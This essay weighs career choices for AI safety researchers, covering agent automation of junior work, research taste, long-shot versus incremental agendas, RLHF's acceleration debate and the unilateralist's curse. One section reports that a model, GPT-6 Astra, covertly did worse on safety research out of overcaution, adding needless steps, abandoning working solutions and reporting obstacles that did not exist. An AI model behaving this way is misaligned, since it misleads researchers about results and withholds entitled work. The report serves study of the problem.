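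This is why employers expect to need fewer people for junior technical work. The preferences of OpenAI's researchers support that expectation. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 would choose the company's latest internal model over the help of a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The group is small and works for a company that sells such models, but the margin is very large.

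Not everyone will have the same access to agents. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A small non-profit can't spend that on each employee, so junior people who execute well may stay useful there for longer than at the large companies.

Automation hasn't yet reduced the amount of human safety work at OpenAI. The time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other work. Growth accelerated after a security incident in July, so it partly reflects the company's changing priorities.

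### A model that did worse work on safety research

Agents may also help some kinds of research less than others. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling its users. Researchers had noticed it adding unnecessary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes one case in which a project was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model.

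To test for this, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

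OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research. The simplest explanation is excessive caution, because many safety tasks involve things that look harmful, such as training a model to evade a monitor. When OpenAI excluded every attempt in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell from 6 percentage points to 0.75.

The failures were hard to see, so a researcher who relies on an agent might conclude that a promising method doesn't work when the agent hadn't tried properly. This makes people more valuable if they know enough to doubt a result and can repeat it themselves. That advantage may not last, because users could switch to a model without the problem. OpenAI also closed the gap in an experiment by subtracting the changes that one training dataset had made to the model, though it hasn't established the cause.

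### Will research taste stay valuable?

Many people conclude that newcomers should develop research taste, which is the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. Teichman's interviewees considered it perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach.

Automation could reward good judgement about which experiments to run. For example, Carla runs ten experiments a month, each worth 1 unit. David runs only five, but he chooses them better, so each is worth 2. They are equally productive. If agents allow each of them to run 50 a month, Carla produces 50 units and David produces 100, because she is no longer faster and his experiments are still worth twice as much.

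The conclusion reverses if agents also become better at choosing. If an agent's own choices are worth 3 units each, Carla and David both produce 150 by letting it choose, and David's taste adds nothing. So the case for developing taste depends on how long people continue to choose better than agents.

Human researchers still seemed better than AI models at judging safety research in August 2026. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, then tested whether models preferred the same ones. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so even the best one may have been little better than guessing.

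Something similar seems to be true in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Infobae reports that OpenAI researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas behind two recent models. Those working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they developed some of the ideas for the newer model in conversation with an agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

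*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on taste. Models and 24 human experts worked on the same eight machine learning problems. They could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code, so programming skill made no difference. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's result with 2.3 times less computing time (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

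TasteVal tests only part of taste, because the problems were fixed and most came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from noise. Alignment research often lacks a reliable score, so people may keep their advantage there longer than in ordinary machine learning.

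Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' submissions or in any of the human experts' submissions, so their experiment doesn't support the claim that people have original ideas and models don't. Most participants in such a comparison, human or model, are doing competent incremental work, and the experiment can't show whether a rare human would have done something different.

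In *TASTE*, the researchers agreed only an estimated 53% of the time before discussing the proposals with each other, which isn't much better than chance. The 77% comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores were far apart. If experienced people agree so little about which proposals are good, a newcomer will struggle to find out whether they have good taste. An employer who says a candidate has good taste may partly mean that the candidate agrees with the employer.

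Taste still looks more worth developing than speed at routine execution. If there is a 50% chance that agents soon choose experiments better than people, David's expected lead over Carla is 25 units a month, up from zero before automation. Nobody knows the real probability, and a skill that takes five years to develop is a worse bet than one that takes one year.

It's also unclear where people will acquire research taste if junior jobs disappear. Iterators have traditionally developed it by running many experiments and seeing which of their guesses were right. Agents could make this easier, since a beginner can now test an idea in one day instead of several. But a beginner who lets an agent choose the experiment, run it and explain the result may learn very little. Beginners would still get most of the practice if they wrote down a prediction before each experiment and repeated some surprising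 results by hand.

Management might be less secure than current shortages suggest. If one researcher with AI agents replaces a team of five, there are fewer people to manage. Coordinating agents may require some of the same skills, but it doesn't involve motivating an employee or settling a dispute between colleagues. Roles that depend on trust between people, such as working with governments, are probably harder to automate. Teichman's interviewees in governance mostly wanted candidates with direct experience of government, because much of what matters there, including political timing and relationships with people who disagree, can't be learned from reading.

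Someone who can't predict which of these skills will last could favour jobs that use several of them. A newcomer who proposes experiments, checks agents' work and supervises an intern at a small organisation keeps more options open than one who mainly writes code to someone else's specification at a famous company. The job at the famous company may still be better if it comes with an excellent mentor, because good supervision is what the field lacks most.

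## When should a researcher choose a long-shot agenda over incremental work?

A long-shot agenda is a research programme that is unlikely to succeed but would have a very large impact if it did, such as an attempt to find an alignment method that works on AI systems of any capability. Incremental work reliably makes modest improvements to existing methods, such as enabling a monitor to detect slightly more cheating.

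Suppose an incremental researcher adds 1 unit of progress over a career, while a long-shot researcher has a 2% chance of finding a solution worth 100 units and otherwise adds nothing. The first person to try the long shot would then add 2 units on average, twice as much as they would through incremental work.

The solution counts only once, however, so each further person adds something only if everyone before them fails. If the attempts are independent, the nth one adds

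2 × 0.98^(n−1)

units in expectation. The long shot is therefore better than incremental work for the first 35 people and worse for everyone after them. In a field of 600, the best arrangement has 35 people on the long shot and 565 on incremental work, which gives about 616 units. The field would get 600 if everyone worked incrementally, and only 100 if everyone took the long shot.

A better chance of success hardly changes how many people should try. With a 4% chance the number is 34, and it never exceeds 37 at any probability, because fewer attempts are needed when each one is more likely to succeed. The size of the payoff matters much more. If the solution were worth 1,000 units, the first 149 people should try.

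Attempts are rarely independent, though. Several theoretical agendas might all assume that very capable AI will be built much like today's language models. Suppose all the attempts share one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and if it is true, each attempt has a 4% chance of success. The first attempt is still worth 2 units, but the nth now adds 2 × 0.96^(n−1), so the long shot is better only for the first 17 people.

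| People already trying | Next person adds, if attempts are independent | Next person adds, if all share one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.33 |
| 17 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The 18th person should look for an agenda that rests on a different assumption. If that agenda has the same odds and is unrelated to the first, they can expect to add 1.5 units by working on it.

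### Should an altruist be neutral to risk?

If 35 researchers each make an independent attempt with a 2% chance of success, a funder who pays for all of them has a 51% chance of at least one success, while each researcher has a 98% chance of a career that produces nothing. The expected contribution per attempt is the same for both, so a researcher who cares only about total progress has no reason to be more cautious than the funder.

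This holds even if each unit of progress adds less value than the last. Suppose value grows with the square root of progress. The square root should apply to the progress of the whole field. If 599 colleagues produce 599 units, a long shot with a 2% chance of producing 100 units still adds 1.9 times as much expected value as an incremental career that produces one. A researcher who applied the square root to their own output alone would score the incremental career at 1 and the long shot at 0.2 (2% of √100), and would never take the long shot.

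Risk neutrality is wrong when progress matters mainly if it reaches some threshold. Suppose the field needs 650 units before very capable AI arrives. If all 600 people work incrementally, they are certain to fall short. If 50 of them switch to the long shot, the field has a 64% chance of reaching that threshold. But if the field needs only 590 units, incremental work is enough, and moving more than ten people to the long shot creates a risk of failure for no benefit. So people who think alignment is badly behind should be more willing to work on long shots than people who think it is nearly on track.

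A researcher also has reasons for caution that a funder doesn't. They need a salary, and most people find it hard to work for ten years without visible results. A failed long shot looks much like incompetence to outsiders, which makes the next job harder to get. These are good reasons to refuse a particular long shot, but they mostly concern the researcher's own life and aren't evidence that the long shot does less good.

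### How rewards divide researchers between agendas

Philosophers of science have studied whether a community of researchers will divide itself sensibly among approaches. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by building models through guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance of success, so everyone uses it, and the problem remains unsolved.

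In Kitcher's first version, a method with n people on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and k is how quickly extra people help. With N people and two methods, at most one of which can work, the best number to put on the better method is

N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k

With 100 chemists, p at 0.6 for crystallography and 0.2 for model-building, and k at 0.05, the best split is 61 on crystallography and 39 on model-building, which gives a 74% chance of finding the structure. If all 100 use crystallography, the chance is 60%. With fewer than about 22 chemists, nobody should build models, so a small field has less reason to diversify than a large one.

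Kitcher asked whether people with baser motives might serve their community better than high-minded ones. Suppose each chemist wants to be the one who finds the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. Crystallography soon becomes crowded, so some chemists switch to model-building, where they have fewer rivals. With the same numbers, they settle at 85 to 15 and have a 70% chance of success, which is most of the way to what the best split would give. *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* raises the objection that people who want glory might also fake results, a problem Kitcher said little about.

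Strevens (2003, *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*) used similar reasoning to explain why science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Repeating a discovery adds little, so a system that rewards only the first can direct researchers to where they are most useful.

But the same reward can also cause bunching. In the long-shot model, suppose that researchers care about credit, and that whoever finds the solution gets credit for all 100 units. People keep joining until their share of the expected credit falls to 1 unit, which happens at 80 people instead of 35. Those 80 people then produce about 80 units, the same as they would have through incremental work, so the long shot has no net benefit. If the solution earned only 50 units of credit, even the first person to try would gain nothing over incremental work. Solutions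 could easily be under-credited like this in alignment, since nobody may be able to confirm that one works until very capable systems exist.

According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of research by Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg, slightly weakening two of the assumptions behind Kitcher's and Strevens's models changes how the scientists in them behave. Real researchers don't know exactly what everyone else is working on, and they disagree about each method's chances. In *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, Heesen models scientists who trade off impact, the chance of success and speed, and finds that those who maximise credit don't form particularly effective communities.

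Communication can also cause researchers to bunch together on the same agenda. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who test two options and share their results. When everyone sees all the results immediately, a few unlucky early ones can make the whole community abandon the better option. Groups that communicated less took longer to agree but were more often right. This seems to be a danger in a field as small as alignment, where a respected person's verdict on an agenda reaches nearly everyone who might have worked on it.

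Kitcher's second version covers methods that need a critical mass of people before they make much progress. A group with a tenth of the people needed to exhaust such a method has less than 3% of the method's full chance of success, and a group with half of them has 50%. Lone researchers have reason to be cautious about such an agenda, because the first person to join adds very little unless others follow, whereas in the long-shot model the first person adds the most.

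### Does risky research pay?

The best-known data come from *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013), which used 6.5 million biomedical abstracts to build a network linking chemicals that appear in the same paper. About 86% of the links in papers from 1983 to 2008 repeated known ones, 12% connected known chemicals for the first time, and 2% involved a new chemical. This mix barely changed, although the number of unexplored links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

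| Type of paper | Average citations | Success rate needed to match a repeat project |
|---|---|---|
| Only known links | 8.38 | – |
| At least one new link | 11.00 | 76% of the repeat project's rate |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 65% of the repeat project's rate |

If nine in ten projects that repeat earlier work lead to a paper, a project with a new chemical has to succeed 58% of the time to get as many citations on average. Foster and colleagues think the real success rate is probably lower, which would mean that risky projects get fewer citations on average. They couldn't check this, because failed projects leave no paper. They also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists did, and suggest that people take risks for the small chance of such recognition. The prize data don't include scientists who took the same risks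 and failed.

The risks in this study are mild compared with those in the long-shot model. A paper with a new chemical gets about 1.5 times as many citations as a repeat paper, while in the model, an alignment solution is worth 100 incremental careers. The study is decent evidence that ordinary career incentives favour safe work, but it can't show whether extreme long shots are worthwhile.

Funders often add to the pressure to do incremental work. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reviews studies in which novel proposals got lower ratings, and evidence that the European Research Council penalized high-risk research. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) adds that hiring could make a field cautious even if none of its members dislike risk, because scientists whose gambles fail don't get laboratories and so don't train students who might gamble too. The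 fact that few researchers work on long shots is therefore weak evidence that long shots are bad.

Incentives seem to change what scientists produce. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who depended mainly on the US National Institutes of Health. The Howard Hughes institute funds people instead of projects, usually for an initial five years, and its first review is lenient. National Institutes of Health grants are shorter, tied to specific projects and hard to renew after a failure.

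After adjusting for earlier achievements, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%, so each paper was about 40% more likely to reach that top 1%. The appointed scientists also moved further from their earlier topics. They produced 35% more flops than the comparison group, where a flop is a paper cited less than anything the scientist had published before the appointment.

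The change of topics is better evidence of greater risk-taking than the flops are. Azoulay and colleagues treat the flops as suggestive evidence because they are harder to explain if the institute merely chose talented people. But with 35% more flops and 39% more papers, the share of flops hardly changed (though the two figures come from different statistical methods). The institute's panel may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Its scientists had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar.

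The two groups' results looked similar for three years after the appointments, and a gap appeared only after four or five. A one-year alignment grant would end long before this kind of freedom had any visible effect.

### Hot streaks, and exploring before focusing

A scientist's best papers tend to come close together. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) followed 20,040 scientists and found that a person's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as chance would predict. About 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, a period when their papers did much better than usual, and most of those had only one. A streak typically lasted 3.7 years and could start at any point in a career. Scientists didn't write more papers during a streak.

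Hot streaks may bear on the choice of agenda because their timing is partly predictable. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) found that scientists tended to work on an unusually wide range of topics before a hot streak and an unusually narrow range during it. When a period of exploring led into a period of focus, the chance that a hot streak began there was 19.2% above the baseline. The chance was below the baseline when scientists explored without focusing afterwards or focused without exploring first.

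This fits the idea that people should sample several agendas before they commit to one, but the effect is small. An increase of 19.2% would raise a 10% baseline chance to 11.9%. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who stumbles on a good result would tend to stay with that topic. Liu and colleagues adjusted for career stage and individual differences, but that doesn't rule out reverse causation.

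The topic that scientists eventually focused on was less likely to be the most recent, most cited or most popular of those they had explored. They seem to have chosen it deliberately instead of defaulting to their latest or best-received work.

### Why estimates for long shots run too high

Nobody can measure a number like the 2% in the model, and guesses at such numbers tend to be too high. One reason is optimism, which Coefficient Giving suspects in its own forecasts. Another reason would apply even if every guess were unbiased.

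Suppose a researcher compares ten long-shot agendas, each worth 1 unit. The researcher's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but they are rough, with lognormal errors (σ = 1). The best-looking agenda will typically seem to be worth about 4.7 units. Among ten incremental projects that are also worth 1 unit each, but whose errors have a σ of only 0.25, the best-looking will seem to be worth about 1.5. The long shot looks three times as good as the incremental project, although they are equally good. Choosing the option with the highest estimate favors options that have been overestimated, and this effect is strongest when there is little evidence to base the estimates on.

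Similarly, when ten people assess one agenda, whoever overestimates it most is the most likely to spend a career on it and recruit others. Its enthusiasts can therefore be honest and intelligent and still estimate its value at several times the true figure.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar agendas, with rougher estimates moved further. Suppose a typical long shot is worth 0.5 units and a particular one looks worth 2. If true values vary as much as the errors do (σ = 1 for both), its expected value is about 1.3, which is still better than incremental work for the first person. But if the payoff is 100 units, this adjustment reduces the number of people who should try from 35 to about 20, and a slightly lower average would remove the case for trying.

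When impact is heavy-tailed, past results usually understate the average. That is a reason to assume a higher average for long shots in general, but it doesn't support the original estimate for the one that looks best.

### How much time is there?

Long shots usually take longer to produce results, which is a serious disadvantage if very capable AI arrives first. Suppose the long shot needs ten years and is worthless if such AI arrives before it is finished. The incremental researcher adds a tenth of a unit each year until the AI arrives.

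| Annual chance that very capable AI arrives | Expected value of the long shot | Expected value of incremental work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 1.2 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.36 |

A long shot and incremental work are about equal if such AI has a 13% chance of arriving each year, which gives it an even chance of arriving within five years. Anyone who expects it sooner, even the first person on an agenda, should prefer incremental work or a long shot that would pay off within a few years. If others are already working on the agenda, or if the 2% figure is too high, incremental work becomes better at a lower annual chance.

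AI agents could weaken this argument by shortening a ten-year programme, particularly one that consists of mathematics or quick experiments. It would then make sense to state the problem precisely now, so that agents can work on it later. The argument could also be weaker if a half-finished solution to alignment is worth little. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) guesses that alignment is 10 to 20% done and not on track to be finished in time. If both are true, steady progress at the present rate fails as surely as a slow long shot. The best response would be to look for faster long shots and to support efforts to delay the most dangerous systems.

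### The 2026 dispute

The disagreement about long shots became unusually explicit on 12 June 2026, when Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett published *PSA* and claimed in its title that almost nobody was working on alignment. They later called the title unnecessarily provocative and narrowed the claim to aligning superintelligent AI. They listed only a few groups working directly on that problem: the Alignment Research Center, which pursues a theoretical bet by Paul Christiano; probably a new organisation called Sequent; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered academics and independent researchers. They took no position on whether it was a mistake for so few people to work on it, and mentioned that neither of them worked on alignment.

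In the most detailed reply, the writer agreed that far more effort goes into incremental improvements than into methods that would work at any level of capability, but estimated that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment research. The writer defended incremental work as a way to align slightly superhuman systems, which could then help with the next ones. The writer considered the Alignment Research Center's work among the most promising on the conceptual difficulties, and thought there was a real chance that other methods would fail during very rapid AI progress, but still thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help.

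Part of the dispute is about which AI systems alignment techniques need to work for. One commenter distinguished techniques that work at any level of capability from those that work for the earliest superintelligent systems. Finding the second kind might be much easier, and might be enough if those systems have time to help align their successors. Others objected to who was on the list, because it included Google DeepMind's research on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, even though debate doesn't scale indefinitely either.

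The rest of the disagreement is mostly about whether lessons from today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. Commenters who think they will pointed out that steam engines came about a century before thermodynamics, and canning about 50 years before germ theory. Those who disagreed cited general relativity, which Einstein derived largely from theory. Trial and error has the better record overall, but early engineering mistakes left survivors who could continue the work, as they did after an explosion at Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people. A failure with superintelligent AI might leave no one to learn from it. One commenter therefore preferred theory, while admitting that theory without experiments has a poor record.

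In the long-shot model, this disagreement is about how much an incremental career is worth. If incremental methods have only a 50% chance of carrying over, an incremental career is worth 0.5 units, and the long shot is better for the first 69 people instead of the first 35. If the chance is 90%, it is better for the first 40. So even someone fairly confident in incremental work should want several dozen people on a long shot like this one, and a pessimist still shouldn't want most of a field of 600 there.

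Recent progress has made some people more confident about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Both give weight to how well current models behave.

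That evidence is relevant, but it comes from systems people can still mostly supervise. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and favours incremental work, told Transformer that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also expect the hardest problems to come with systems much more capable than people. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models have been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

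The reply was probably right that incremental work helps, and Nguyen and Barnett were right that few people work on the alternatives. Together, these points favour moving a modest number of people, but it is less clear who should move. One commenter on *PSA* noted that outsiders have limited access to the largest models and so struggle to compete with company teams on improving them. Outsiders therefore give up less by choosing theory. *What just happened?* credits Christiano's public writing with much of the field's earlier shift towards pragmatic, empirical research, yet his own bet comes first on the list of long shots.

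### Choosing and combining

The long shot is the better choice when most of the following are true:

- Few people are working on the agenda, or on others that depend on the same assumption.
- Its expected value is still at least twice that of incremental work after a large correction for optimism.
- It could pay off within the time that the researcher expects to have.
- The researcher can state what success would look like. Coefficient Giving won't fund a project without this.
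- The researcher has savings or patient funding, and could do incremental work later if the agenda fails.

Incremental work is better for someone who is unusually well placed to do it, such as through a job with access to the most capable models, or who would otherwise join a crowded long-shot agenda mainly for its prestige. It is also usually better for newcomers who can't yet judge agendas, because they would be relying on the estimates of the people who chose to work on each one, and those are the most likely to be inflated.

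Many researchers can start on a long shot and switch to incremental work later. Suppose a researcher can find out in the first two of ten years whether the assumption behind a long shot is true. If it is false, they switch and still add 0.8 units of incremental work. With a 50% chance that the assumption is true, the option to switch raises the long shot's expected value from 2 units to 2.4. The test also helps other researchers decide whether to join. If the assumption holds, each attempt has a 4% chance of success and 34 people should work on the agenda. If it doesn't, nobody should. An early test by one or two people is therefore much better than having 17 people commit before anyone knows.

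A researcher can also use a grant won for safe projects to fund a risky one. Azoulay and colleagues recount that in 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi applied to the National Institutes of Health with three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier research and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He got the grant and put almost all his effort into the third project. Four years later the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored them, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. People rarely tell such stories about scientists whose risky projects failed, and Capecchi thought that failure would have ended his funding.

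Splitting time evenly is less promising for an agenda that needs a critical mass of effort, since half the effort may give much less than half the chance of success. A researcher with such an agenda could do incremental work full time for a few years, while saving money and finding collaborators, and then work on the long shot full time. The delay is a serious drawback if very capable AI is close. It would also help to write down in advance what result, by what date, would be a reason to stop, because a failing long shot looks the same as a slow one for years.

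## What if the largest effects can also be harmful?

An alignment project can do damage by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner, by showing people how to get around a safeguard, or by making an unsafe model look safe. The harm from a failed project can therefore exceed the effort spent on it, although people who argue for pursuing outliers usually assume that only the effort is lost. That assumption holds for investors in start-ups, who can't lose more than they put in.

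A long shot with a 2% chance of producing 100 units of progress has an expected value of 2 units for the first person who tries it, twice that of an incremental career. If it also has a 1% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 1 unit, the same as the incremental career. With a 2% chance of that harm, its expected value is zero.

Possible harm also reduces the number of people who should try the long shot, because each extra attempt adds less benefit than the one before but could still cause a new accident. Without that risk, the long shot is better than incremental work for the first 35 people. If each attempt has a 0.25% chance of doing 100 units of harm, that falls to the first 24. At 1%, the long shot is no better than incremental work even for the first person. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.25% chance from a 1% chance, and a clean record doesn't help much, since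 a field that finished 100 projects, each with a 1% chance of disaster, would still have a 37% chance of seeing none.

The top projects' share of total impact becomes misleading when some projects do harm. Suppose the best of 100 projects produces 50 units of benefit, 98 produce 1 unit each and the last produces nothing. The total is 148 units, and the best project accounts for 34% of it. If the last project does 100 units of harm instead, the total falls to 48 and the best project's share rises to 104%. With 140 units of harm the share would be 625%, and with 150 it would be negative, although the best project still produces 50 units in every case. Reporting benefits and harms separately is clearer.

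### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The longest-running dispute about harm from alignment research concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Paul Christiano and his co-authors introduced its modern form in 2017. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI because he expected more ambitious alignment methods, such as debate between AI systems, to need the same techniques. OpenAI later used RLHF in training ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in late 2022.

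Critics argue that RLHF made chatbots commercially useful, which drew money into AI and left less time to make it safe. Conjecture's *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* adds that a small step taken early can have large consequences, because progress compounds. If capabilities grow exponentially, a one-off boost does create an ever larger gap in capability, but it brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time. The effect on timing grows only if the boost also raises the growth rate, for example by attracting investors and competitors, as critics think ChatGPT did.

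Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have hidden how capable the models were, leading to faster and more abrupt progress later. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

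In the comments, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion, which would have been 2 to 5% of the critic's figure for all AI investment in 2023. Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought very capable AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic thought it was 8 to 16 weeks.

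Four weeks of work by 600 technical researchers is 46 person-years, and 16 weeks is 185. But the loss may be smaller. If every stage of AI development comes four weeks earlier, researchers still have as long as before to study each generation of models. They lose time from before those models existed, when the field was smaller. If it had 100 researchers then, four weeks of their work is only 8 person-years. Christiano made a similar point about 2018. If the race that followed ChatGPT also shortened the later stages, the loss is much larger.

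The evidence on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT is mixed. Christiano had seen comparisons in which an OpenAI model trained with RLHF was only modestly better than one trained without it. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, disagreed in *What just happened?* (2026). He cited OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times as large. This probably overstates the benefit, since the small model was trained to please those raters. Ngo also mentioned Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and was apparently trained without RLHF, but others thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that a real chatbot needed RLHF. On balance, RLHF probably mattered a good deal for ChatGPT, though other methods might have caught up fairly soon.

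Ngo questions the replaceability argument, which says that someone else would do the work anyway. People motivated by alignment helped build the chatbots that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each developed in 2022. When they relied on this argument, the "someone else" was often a colleague in the same community who was reasoning the same way. Three teams can all go ahead because each expects the other two to, even if none would have started alone.

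Ngo doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. Several commenters objected that he couldn't discredit the research without saying how large its harms were. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise AI on tasks people struggle to judge, accepted many of Ngo's examples. But he considered some acceleration almost inevitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and fixing them makes the products sell. He also thought the situation could be much worse, since current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't.

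Another commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually a harsh critic of such work, had praised an early RLHF paper for measuring how far the method could go before it broke down. Ngo said this moved him slightly towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

Nine years after the 2017 paper, well-informed people still disagree about whether this research did more good than harm. A newcomer will find it even harder to predict whether a project's net impact will be good or bad.

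### The unilateralist's curse

Several teams often hold the same risky result, and once one of them publishes it, the others can't take it back. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that such groups will release harmful results too often, even if everyone wants to do good, because the team most optimistic about publishing decides for all of them. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

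Suppose the true value of publishing is V, which is negative, and each of N teams estimates it with an independent error. A team publishes if its own estimate is above zero. The chance that at least one team publishes is

1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each team has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. With four teams, the chance that somebody publishes is 50%, and with ten it is 82%. No team needs to be reckless or biased for this to happen.

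Joseph Rotblat's story has some of these features. In 1939 Rotblat, a physicist, realised that splitting uranium could cause an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he began to fear a German bomb and told colleagues about his idea, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

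The rule the teams follow affects how often harmful and beneficial results become public. The table applies the same model to five teams.

| Rule | Chance of publishing a harmful result (V = −1) | Chance of publishing a beneficial result (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each team decides alone | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Any team can veto | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote stops nearly all of the harmful releases and blocks few of the beneficial ones. If any one team can veto a release, the most pessimistic team decides, and more than half of the beneficial results stay hidden.

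Teams that can't talk to each other can still raise their own threshold for publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a case in which results are worth zero on average and their values vary as much as the errors in the teams' estimates. If there are two teams, each should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1. With four teams, this cuts the chance of releasing the harmful result from 50% to 9%, while the beneficial one is still released 94% of the time.

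Votes work less well when the teams make the same errors. Alignment researchers read the same papers, and many work for companies that profit from the same results, so five of their opinions may be little more informative than one. People who avoided a line of research because they thought it was dangerous won't have the result, so they may not get a vote. A vote also doesn't account for the size of the harm. If four teams expect a small benefit and the fifth has found a specific way to cause a disaster, the majority is probably wrong. It is therefore better for teams to compare their reasons than to count votes.

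### Precautions for ambitious work

Before starting an ambitious project, a researcher can write down the worst plausible outcome, who would cause it, and how soon those people would have found the result anyway. Coefficient Giving checks its grants in a similar way and looks for projects whose worst case is acceptable.

A common mistake is to count the benefits as one's own contribution while treating the harms as inevitable. Suppose a result does 10 units of good and 12 units of harm a year, and a rival would otherwise have found it six months later. The researcher's counterfactual impact is −1 unit, but someone who counts only the benefits will get +5.

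The lead times can differ, however, and Christiano's defence is strongest if they do. Suppose his team made RLHF available to alignment researchers three years earlier, but without his team companies would have developed it for their products only a few months later than they did. Then the extra benefit lasted much longer than the extra harm. But a researcher who wants to do a project can easily persuade themselves that its lead times differ in this way.

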